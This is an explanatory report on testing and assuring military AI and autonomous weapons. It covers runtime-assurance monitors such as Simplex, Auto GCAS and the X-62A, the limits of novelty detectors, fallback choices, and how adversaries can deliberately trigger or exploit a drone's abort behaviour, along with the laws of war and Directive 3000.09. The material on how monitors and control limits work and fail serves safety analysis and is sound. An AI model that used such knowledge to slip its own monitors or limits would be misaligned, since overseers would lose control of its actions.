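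Cummings's most striking example happened in San Francisco in late 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street at night and knocked her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Its camera had detected her and its accelerometers had registered a collision, but it had no sensor underneath and no stored record that she had been there. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, but it was harmful here because the woman had fallen under the car a few seconds earlier. A simulation would have revealed this problem only if someone had written that sequence of events into it.

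Half of the crashes also began with a cautious action. Braking for a possible obstacle is safe on an empty road but dangerous when another driver is close behind. A drone that turns for home whenever it is unsure could cause similar trouble by flying unexpectedly toward a friendly air-defence battery, but testers would see this only if they included the battery in the test.

Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI and share their costs and results. She does not want to ban AI weapons, because the same technology has so many civilian uses. She admits that ranges are expensive, and the Department of Defense says that the most realistic tests take a long time and cannot cover many situations. Thirty live flights without a failure would only show that a drone's failure rate is probably below 10%.

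Live tests are still worth their cost if they are used to discover kinds of failure rather than to measure failure rates. If a problem affects one flight in 20, 60 flights have a 95% chance of revealing it. Testers can then add the problem to the simulator and find out how often it occurs in other conditions. A problem that affects one flight in 1,000 would need about 3,000 flights for the same chance, which is more than most programmes could afford. Car companies found their rare problems by driving on ordinary streets among ordinary drivers, but no test range has a real enemy on it, so some weapon failures will probably appear first in combat.

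Live, virtual and constructive testing combines live trials with simulation. A real drone flies while its computer receives signals from simulated targets and threats, and people may operate other simulated systems alongside it. This exposes the drone to real wind, vibration and processor delays without anyone firing at it, but the simulated enemy's behavior is still limited by what its programmers could imagine.

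### When the software changes

A test result applies directly only to the software version tested. Suppose that a drone gets new software every week and that testers can manage 100 live flights in that time. Even if every flight succeeded, the testers could conclude only that the version's failure rate is probably below 3%. Thirty thousand clean trials of last month's version would be reassuring, but the new software could fail in ways that the old version did not.

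The Department of Defense recommends isolating safety-critical code from the rest, so that a change to a less important program needs only a short test. This works when the parts are separate, but not within a neural network, where retraining can undo earlier progress. Regression testing, which means rerunning all the old tests on each new version, will catch a lost ability only if an old test covered it.

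The department also encourages testers to use Bayesian statistics to combine results from before and after a system is updated. How much weight the earlier results should get depends on how similarly the two versions behave. Testers have to partly assume how similar they are, even though the update puts that similarity in doubt.

A few systems may keep learning while in use. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable at first but could later keep the vehicle off passable brown ground. Such a system can also lose what it learned about rare events after a long run of ordinary ones. After a year of watching an empty fence, a sentry robot might no longer be able to recognise a surrender. If each robot learns from its own experience, an army with 1,000 of them will eventually have 1,000 different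 versions, and testing one will become less and less useful for predicting how the others behave.

Freezing the software would keep the test results valid but leave the drone vulnerable to new decoys. The practical alternative is to keep testing after deployment. The Department of Defense recommends logging what fielded systems do, collecting reports from users and having teams continue to attack the systems, partly because many of the most serious failures are too rare to appear earlier. A force that launches 300 drones a day would complete 30,000 missions in 100 days, but each failure it discovers this way may be a real attack on the wrong target.

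### Who is left to check

It is unclear how much of this monitoring will happen. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. Auditors surveyed officials about ten AI projects. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles.

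Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four had not, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The four may be the greater concern, because a team that found risks must have looked for them, while a team that found none may have a safe system or may not have looked hard enough. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, when a team might not be expected to have all the answers.

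The auditors caution that ten projects out of at least 378 cannot show what is typical. The survey also took place in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth told the armed forces to put speed first. The findings about the Pentagon's central AI offices do not depend on the sample. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve such problems together did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. NPR reports that the Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

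The office that independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions has shrunk as well. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut staff and drop any work that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office went from 89 authorised civilian posts that month to 30 in June, then back up to 45 by January 2026. The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, but there are now about 3.8 programmes per post, up from 3.0.

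Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. Their office had just lost half its posts, which may have influenced their views, but the staffing figures make those views plausible. Many newer weapons also bypass the office. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It had received $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

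The reorganisation streamlined some of the office's processes, and Hegseth's complaint that staffing and committee decisions take months or years is serious in a war where decoys change every few weeks. But having fewer testers will not necessarily get weapons delivered sooner. GAO noted in December 2025 that Pentagon programmes have reported that problems discovered during testing contribute to delays. A fault takes longer to fix when testers find it in a finished weapon than in a prototype. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the auditors made 13 recommendations after finding that Pentagon policies did not fully reflect good practice. Good practice includes involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, which both require testers to be available from the start.

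## What can a system do when it meets something it does not recognise?

Testers cannot try every situation, so engineers also have to decide what a weapon should do when it meets one that wasn't tested. In a fallback, the system detects that something is wrong, switches from its usual software to something simpler, and reaches a state in which it can do little harm. For a drone that has lost its radio link and is approaching a bus, this could mean flagging the bus as unlike anything in its training images, shutting off the program that steers toward the target, and flying home. If the software does not flag the bus, the other two steps will not start.

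### Scoring what looks unusual

A novelty detector gives each image a score for how unusual it is and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors treat a low top score from the classifier as a sign of novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often works as well as more elaborate methods. But classifiers can give high scores to kinds of object that were not in their training data. If the detector flags only images with a top score below 0.80, it will not flag a bus that the classifier labels "launcher" with a score of 0.94.

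Other detectors use the raw scores from which the classifier calculates its shares. They can tell apart two objects with the same share for "launcher" when one has a high raw score and the other a low one. This helps only if unfamiliar objects get low raw scores.

Detectors can also measure how far a new image is from the training images. Just before it calculates its scores, a network condenses each image into a list of numbers called features. The training images form clusters of similar features, one for launchers, one for tanks and so on. The detector flags a new image if its features are too far from the nearest cluster.

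With any of these methods, designers have to choose a threshold. Suppose that a drone force meets 1,000 scenes, of which 20 are unfamiliar, and that its detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It catches 19 unfamiliar scenes and misses one, but it also stops 49 attacks needlessly. Only 28% of its flags are justified. Other thresholds might give these results:

| Setting | Unfamiliar scenes flagged | Familiar scenes flagged | Unfamiliar scenes missed | Needless stops |
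|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 80% | 1% | 4 | 10 |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 1 | 49 |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 0.2 on average | 196 |

Moving from the lax to the middle setting adds about 13 needless stops for each extra unfamiliar scene caught, and moving from the middle to the strict setting adds about 184 for each.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what is lost when the system stops. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) compares lift doors with a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground. Lift designers can accept false alarms because passengers can nearly always take the stairs, but they can't accept doors that close on people. A needless manoeuvre interrupts the jet's mission, so the designers of its system kept false alarms very rare. An army that can send another drone tomorrow can set its drones to stop more readily than an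 army whose target will be gone in a minute.

The number of frames a drone checks while filming its target also affects the setting. If each of 50 frames had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, and one flag were enough to stop the attack, the drone would break off 92% of its attacks on familiar targets. The real figure would be lower because consecutive frames look alike. Designers could also reduce these false stops by requiring several flags in a row, but the drone would then get closer to the bus before stopping.

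### How well do the detectors work?

Li and colleagues argue that users want to know whether an object is unfamiliar, but most detectors measure something else. A low top score shows that no known category fits clearly better than the others. A launcher half hidden behind a truck could be flagged for this reason, even though both vehicles are familiar. A large distance shows that an object's features are unusual, but a network learns only the features that separate its known categories, so this measure can miss other differences.

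In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector would flag pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. It scored 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nothing in training had required the network to separate cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A detector this weak would probably have to stop most attacks on familiar targets to catch 95% of unfamiliar scenes.

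Dogs were a deliberately hard case because they look like cats, but the problem also appeared in networks trained on a thousand categories. Li and colleagues gave a simple program labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no detector in the field would have, and it still could not cleanly separate the harder sets. Keeping only the most useful features raised the distance-based detector's score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at catching others. An army that tuned its detector to decoys it had already seen might therefore make it less likely to flag new kinds.

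Detectors do much better when unfamiliar images differ more obviously from the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several detectors performed well on a standard set of small photographs. But they gave overlapping scores to different kinds of unfamiliar image, so the scores were a poor guide to what was wrong. A flag might mean fog, a decoy or a crowd of civilians, and a commander might want a different response to each.

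Armies also cannot choose a detector by published results alone. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector for one collection of images was not the best for another. Changing only the underlying model also changed the ranking, so an army would have to compare detectors on its own images and repeat the comparison after major updates to the model.

An army could try to predict how accurate a model will be in a new region before sending it there, instead of judging each image. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten prediction methods using 29 sets of unfamiliar data and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificially corrupted images, but were unreliable for the complex real-world changes where an army would most need them.

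### Switching to something simpler

Once software has flagged a problem, something else has to take control. The usual arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, combines a complex controller that does the job well but nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup before the system breaks a safety limit. This is a form of runtime assurance, which the Department of Defense recommends for testing autonomous systems.

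The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to work. Suppose that a drone must not cross a border, flies at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If *v* is its speed and *a* its braking rate, it needs this distance to stop:

*v*² ÷ 2*a* = 400 ÷ 10 = 40 metres

If the monitor switched only when the drone reached the border, the drone would cross it by 40 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch at least 40 metres before the border, or 160 metres if the drone flies twice as fast. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

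Engineers can check this rule with algebra and a few braking tests, however complicated the main software is. They also don't have to verify the monitor again when the main software changes, which would suit an army that updates its drones every week. Even the backup can be complex if the monitor checks the backup's commands while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a case study in which neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

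The monitor and backup add parts that can fail and give hackers more to attack, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against them where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### A jet that pulls itself up

The best evidence that runtime assurance works comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which engineers began installing on US F-16 fighters in 2014. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The computer continually calculates the path the jet would take if it began to recover immediately, and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the computer levels the wings and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It gives control back when the jet is clear.

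Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor radioed the student three times to pull up. During the third call, Auto GCAS took over, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, though that figure describes its capability rather than its record.

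The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and it would then save nobody. In a 1995 study of when a recovery feels necessary, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. Based on the results, the designers decided not to count a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

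### Dogfights with a safety pilot aboard

The X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, uses a runtime assurance monitor to supervise AI. The monitor tracks more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The monitor dates from the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when it installed the AI.

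In December 2022, AI programs flew the jet in 12 tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the safety trips let engineers change the programs and fly them again within hours. By September 2023, the jet had made 21 such flights and engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The AI fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet, and the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the AI.

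These flights are good evidence that engineers can safely test unproven software in a fast jet. They are weaker evidence of how well the AI fights, because officials declined to say how often it won, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pointed out that the X-62A did not yet use real sensors or face uncooperative opponents and contested conditions. In April 2026, the jet used a real infrared sensor for 27 AI-controlled intercepts of aircraft over eight flights, according to D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Engineers also tested rules that keep an AI within limits set by the user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency,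 announced that AI was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human on the loop.

An abrupt switch can be unpleasant for a pilot and can end a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A that mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

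The computer calculates how much room the jet would have left if it immediately began its backup manoeuvre, a level U-turn. If that margin is *h*, the backup's share of the command, λ, is *e* to the power of −β*h*. Engineers choose β to set how early the backup begins to take effect. With an invented β of 0.01 per foot, the backup would supply less than 1% of the command at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and all of it at zero.

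In September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 tests over five flights and tried to break the software's limits. In one test, the jet stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, as required. In another, which limited the force on the pilot, the jet exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because it took a moment to respond to commands. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 tests as successes, which is reasonable for a limit with a safety margin above it. For a limit that must never be exceeded, a designer would have to set the software's limit lower.

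### Why "civilian" is harder to monitor than altitude

The monitor has to check only that the jet's altitude is between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. An instrument measures the altitude, its changes can be predicted from physics, and a U-turn can keep the jet within bounds. None of this is true of a rule against attacking civilians. No instrument measures whether someone is a civilian, so the monitor would need a recognition model, which could fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the model it supervises. Even a perfect picture may not show whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer. No backup can undo a mistaken strike after the missile has hit.

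Flight testers avoid this problem by limiting what they try to assure. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for one such test, covers collisions and a geofence (a boundary the aircraft must not cross). It assumes a preplanned flight with no adversary.

Designers can use measurable substitutes, such as a monitor that blocks any attack within 300 metres of a hospital on its map. This rule is easy to verify, but it protects only what is on the map. Auto GCAS also depends on a map, but terrain changes little, while buildings can change use. A military database still listed the building in Minab as part of a base after it had become a school. False satellite signals could also cause a drone to miscalculate its position and attack too close to a hospital, even though the monitor is applying the rule correctly to the position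 it has been given.

Monitors therefore have to check their own inputs. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the jet upside down and pull toward the ground. This is sensible in a piloted jet because the pilot stays in control. On an attack drone with nobody watching, switching off the monitor would leave the unverified software in charge. Such a drone needs a rule that prevents it from attacking unless the monitor is working.

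### Where is it safe to end up?

A car can usually stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. A weapon has to do something safe with both its movement and its warhead, and the choices have different weaknesses:

| Fallback | What it requires | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Time to wait | A real threat gets through |
| Return | Navigation, enough battery and a safe route | The drone gets lost, or friendly forces shoot it down |
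| Self-destruct | An empty place to explode | Debris injures people, or the charge fails |
| Ask an operator | A working link and time to answer | The answer comes late or rests on too little information |

Holding fire is usually safe for an attacking drone, since at worst the launcher escapes and may attack later. But if a ship has 25 seconds until a missile arrives and its software stops shooting whenever a track looks odd, a slightly unusual missile will hit the ship.

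A simple calculation shows how much the right choice can vary. Let *q* be the chance that the object is a real threat, *M* the harm if the weapon holds fire against a threat, and *W* the harm if it attacks the wrong thing. Attacking does less expected harm only if:

*q* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

If a launcher left alone would kill one person on average before the army got another chance to destroy it, and the bus carries 49 people, the drone should attack only when the chance that it is facing a launcher is above 98%. If a missile would kill 30 sailors and the only other possibility is a friendly jet with a crew of two, the ship should fire once the chance of a missile passes about 6%. If the other possibility is an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold is about 91%. The calculation leaves out the law and much else, but it shows why a ship needs more than a flag that means only "unfamiliar"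 to choose a fallback.

Returning to base becomes impossible partway through a flight. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second for 30 minutes can cover 36 km, so it has to turn back within 18 km of its base. Beyond that, it may only be able to land, crash or explode. Designers can ensure that the drone is always able to return by shortening the mission, but this halves its reach.

Self-destruction keeps the drone's software and explosives from the enemy. It may be the best choice over open ground or water, but over a town it can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A charge that fails to explode also leaves a live warhead on the ground. If 5% of charges failed, 1,000 self-destructing drones would leave 50 live warheads.

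Designers also have to decide when a fallback ends. A system can return to its normal software as soon as the problem clears, or it can wait for a further condition, such as a person's approval. Auto GCAS keeps control until the jet's path is clear. If a drone resumed its attack as soon as the flag disappeared, it might strike the bus after a cloud changed the light and cleared the flag for one frame. Requiring a person's approval would prevent this, but a jammed drone could not receive that approval and so could not resume.

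### Handing over to a person

A system can refer the decision to an operator, who may recognise what the software does not but needs time to understand the scene. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second alerts the operator 100 metres from the target, the operator has five seconds to respond. To allow a 30-second check, the drone must send the alert from 600 metres away, when the target is smaller on the screen and the software may not yet have flagged anything.

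An operator who has been busy with other drones also has to find out where this one is, what it was sent to attack and why it stopped. A useful request for help would show the original order, a current picture and the reason for the flag. The reason may be hard to supply, since detectors are poor at distinguishing kinds of novelty. The drone should also hold fire if nobody answers, so that a busy operator does not approve an attack by default.

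The X-62A avoids most of these difficulties. Its safety pilots sit in the jet and watch the whole flight, and the computer steadies the aircraft before giving them control. Even so, Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a safety trip "things still look like they're going bad initially". An operator who had been watching another screen would have more trouble taking over.

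Late human action can also make a good automatic response worse. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* reports that in tests of an early ground-collision system, a jet could lose hundreds of feet of altitude if the pilot overrode the system for 0.3 seconds. The designers responded by locking pilots out of some controls during a recovery. But the requirements Hobbs and colleagues list for Auto GCAS let a pilot interrupt it, and being able to turn it off helped pilots trust it. Because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, a lockout is easier to justify for avoiding the ground than for choosing a target.

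Needless flags also take up the operator's time. At the middle setting, the 1,000 scenes produce 68 flags. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take 34 minutes, with more than 24 spent on familiar scenes. An operator can manage this over a day, but not when 20 drones send flags at once.

### An enemy who triggers the fallback

Unlike the terrain that Auto GCAS avoids, an enemy can learn what makes a drone abort and deliberately trigger it. If the detector flags launchers under bright tarpaulins as unfamiliar, crews will cover their launchers with them. In the example with 980 familiar scenes, a detector that needlessly flags 5% of them leaves 931 attacks. If the enemy raised that share to 60%, only 392 would remain. An enemy could also jam drones so that they return home, then follow them to their base.

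The enemy gains less if a flagged object gets a second look. For example, the drone could circle out of range, record the location and send it when the link returns, so a person could examine the target. The tarpaulin would then delay the attack without preventing it. But this takes people and time, and the launcher may move first.

Commanders may instead loosen the threshold or turn the detector off. Pilots expected that they would do the same with a collision-avoidance system after one false alarm, and a commander who is losing launchers every day has a stronger reason to. The enemy's trick would then also have removed the protection for buses. Designers could lock some settings and let commanders loosen others, but they would have to choose which before the war.

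A ship has the opposite incentive. If its software fires at anything unfamiliar that approaches fast, the enemy can use up its interceptors by sending cheap decoys. A ship with 20 missiles would have none left for a real attack after firing one at each of 20 decoys.

### Limiting the damage when the software notices nothing

All of these fallbacks depend on some part of the system detecting a problem. But limits on where, how long and how often a weapon may attack still work when the software is wrong but assigns high confidence to its answer. The Pentagon's rule on ending engagements, in Directive 3000.09, also relies on such limits.

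In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre suggests judging an autonomous weapon by how much damage it could do before a person can intervene. The damage depends on how destructive each attack is, how often the weapon attacks and how long people take to find out and stop it. Suppose 50 drones share a fault that makes them attack buses, and each attacks every five minutes. If their commander needs ten minutes to discover the fault and recall them, they will make 100 attacks.

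Drones that share software can all fail at once, and the average failure rate does not reveal this danger. If each of 50 drones has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the average is half a faulty drone per mission, and it is practically impossible for all 50 to be faulty. If they share software with a 1% chance of a fault, the average is the same, but all 50 are faulty in one mission in a hundred. Running a different model on each half of the fleet could limit a fault to that half, as long as the two models don't make the same mistake.

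An army could cut the 100 attacks to 50 by limiting each drone to one shot, or to ten by sending five drones ahead of the others and checking their results. Faster reporting would also help, but jamming can block both the report and the recall, so each drone needs built-in limits.

A system can enforce a limit on shots with a counter, on time with a clock, and on area with a navigation unit if nobody is feeding it false signals. These limits are as easy to monitor as altitude. A limit on target type, such as "tanks only", is much weaker because it relies on the recognition software that may be at fault. It is stronger when the target emits a signal the system can measure, such as a certain radar frequency, although an enemy can imitate this too.

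Limits reduce military effectiveness. A drone allowed to search for only ten minutes will miss a launcher that arrives in the eleventh, and a ship with a low limit on shots could reach it while still under attack and have to stop defending itself. Tight limits, like holding fire, suit attacking drones better than defensive weapons.

### Automated systems that react to each other

Damage can also spread between systems that each work as designed. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1,000 points, roughly 9%, and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. US market regulators traced part of the fall to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts. It was programmed to sell faster when others traded more, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth, which increased trading, so the selling program sold faster.

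The exchange that handled the contracts then paused trading in them for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The cause of the fall is still disputed, and prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that day to deceive other traders' programs. But the pause shows that even a few seconds can break a loop between machines. Hobbs and colleagues cite the "circuit breakers" that stop US share trading after large falls as another kind of fallback.

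No institution can pause both sides in a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading. Suppose that each side's drones answer every attack with 1.5 attacks on average. A single attack then leads to about 58 attacks in the tenth round of responses. If people take 30 minutes to approve each round, ten rounds take five hours, and leaders have time to telephone each other. If software responds in ten seconds, the ten rounds take less than two minutes. The attacks die out if each one provokes only half an attack on average, so the rules for responding matter as much as the speed.

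Wong and colleagues describe a wargame about this danger in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from RAND, a US research organisation. Players represented countries in a future East Asian crisis in which both sides had autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation, and the machines were worse than people at recognising signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. One game cannot show how likely this is in a real crisis, and the players had to imagine how the machines would behave. The mechanism is still plausible, because turning a ship away to show restraint helps only if the other side's software treats that move as a reason to stop.

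An army can still limit its own part in such a loop. If each of its drones may fire only once without new permission, the exchange has to slow down once they have all fired, whatever the enemy's software does. The risk is that an enemy without such a limit could keep attacking while the army's drones wait for permission.

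## What do law and policy require before human involvement is reduced?

Built-in limits on where, when and how often a drone may fire contain the damage if its software fails. They are also a commander's main way of obeying the law when jamming has cut the link and nobody can recall the drone. International humanitarian law (the laws of war) places duties on people rather than machines, so the officer who launches the drone is accountable for that decision.

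Many of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States and Israel are not, though the US government accepts many of the protocol's rules as binding custom.

### Doubt, cancellation and surrender

The treaty requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. It sets a similar presumption for places that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. The Pentagon added a presumption of civilian status to its law of war manual in 2023. None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified the treaty, it stated that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops.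 Under that interpretation, a ship's crew with seven seconds to decide could fire at an unclear contact more readily than a drone unit could attack an unclear vehicle.

Recognition software calculates a score, and engineers choose the score above which the weapon may attack. Engineers who set that threshold at 0.90 are deciding in advance how much doubt is acceptable, but only if the scores are accurate. In the earlier example of a detector over a town, only 9% of the alarms were right. An officer who knew this would have good reason to doubt any alarm, even one scoring 0.94, but the drone would attack because that score is above the threshold. Designers could treat unfamiliarity as a form of doubt by making the drone hold fire whenever its novelty detector flags something, but the law equally protects civilians whom it fails to flag.

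Attackers must also do everything feasible to check that a target is military. This duty was probably more relevant in Minab than the presumption about schools, because officers may have had no doubt about a building that their database listed as part of a base.

An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A drone operator who sees over a working link that the target is a civilian bus therefore has to call off the attack. If the link is jammed, only the drone's camera records the bus, and an army could argue that it has broken no rule because nothing became apparent to any person. But this reading would give armies a reason to build weapons that nobody can watch, and it is hard to reconcile with the separate duty to choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians.

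Militaries have long used weapons that nobody can recall. A gunner cannot stop a shell in flight, and some cruise missiles fly for more than an hour, but a person chooses where each will land before it is fired. A drone that searches for half an hour selects its target after launch, so the target and its surroundings may differ from anything the person considered.

The law also forbids attacks on people who clearly show they want to surrender, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves. Commanders may not deny quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking these rules.

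A drone close enough to recognise a soldier is also close enough for the soldier to raise his hands in surrender to it. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones in this way, which worked because pilots were watching. Artillery is lawful even though its crews cannot accept a surrender, but a soldier under shellfire usually has nobody nearby to surrender to.

Before adopting a new weapon, parties to the treaty must determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can assess only the circumstances that someone has anticipated, and only the version under review. If a review took 30 days and engineers updated the software every week, the drones in the field would be about four versions ahead of the one the lawyers had reviewed.

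### Can a commander decide everything before launch?

Some governments think a commander can meet these duties before launch. For example, the commander might study an area, find no civilians, and set the drone to attack only tanks in that area, and only for the next 15 minutes. On this view, those choices are the human judgment the law requires, much as an artillery officer's choice of coordinates is.

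The strength of this argument depends on how quickly the area could change. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter a desert valley at random, one every ten hours on average. If the drone searches for *t* hours, the chance that at least one vehicle arrives is:

1 − *e*^(−*t*/10)

This is 2.5% for a 15-minute search and 45% for a six-hour one. On a road that carries one civilian vehicle a minute, about 15 would pass even during the shorter search. A time limit therefore protects civilians well where they are rare, but on a busy road almost all of the protection has to come from the recognition software.

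The commander also has to know how often vehicles pass through the valley. If nearby fighting sends refugees that way, the rate may rise from one vehicle every ten hours to one a minute, and the commander cannot pass this on to a drone whose communications are jammed. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects more broadly that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. This is true of a six-hour search of a whole district, but much less so of a 15-minute search of one empty valley, where the commander knows the place and time within narrow limits and is uncertain mainly about which tank the drone will hit.

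Limiting the type of target can also help. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank does not switch to civilian use in this way, so the commander has fewer changes to miss after launch. But this limit would not protect the bus beside the road, because the drone's software has misclassified it as a launcher, which is military by nature.

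### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy on these questions is in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 text does not require a human in the loop, and it lays out how officials can approve autonomous weapon systems. Individual commanders may still insist on approving every attack. Many people believe the directive does require a human in the loop, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

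Instead, the Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the US government told other countries at UN talks that the term was flexible because no single level of judgment suits every situation. Choosing the valley, the 15 minutes and the tanks could therefore count as enough judgment, even if nobody sees the target before the drone strikes it.

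The directive also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and show that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. After the weapon enters service, the armed service that owns it must watch for changes in the environment that require new tests. These rules address many of the causes of failure in unfamiliar conditions, but they set no pass mark beyond "sufficient confidence", so one official could accept 300 trials without a failure while another could require 30,000.

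The most important rule for unforeseen situations is that a weapon must end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A drone permitted to search for 15 minutes must stop when the time runs out, and its operator cannot extend the search if the link is jammed. But the rule applies only when the weapon reaches a limit it can detect. If the bus appears in the right valley after nine minutes and the software mislabels it as a launcher, the drone is within all its limits and can attack.

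Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary responsible for research joins them before development, and the under secretary responsible for purchasing joins them before fielding. They must confirm that the design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, that the tests were realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, its data and the way units use it.

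Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from the rules on testing and human judgment:

| Use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone follows a truck that its pilot has locked onto | No | The weapon is semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun fires automatically at missiles while the crew supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks |
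| The same gun fires automatically at people | Yes | The exemption covers only attacks on equipment |
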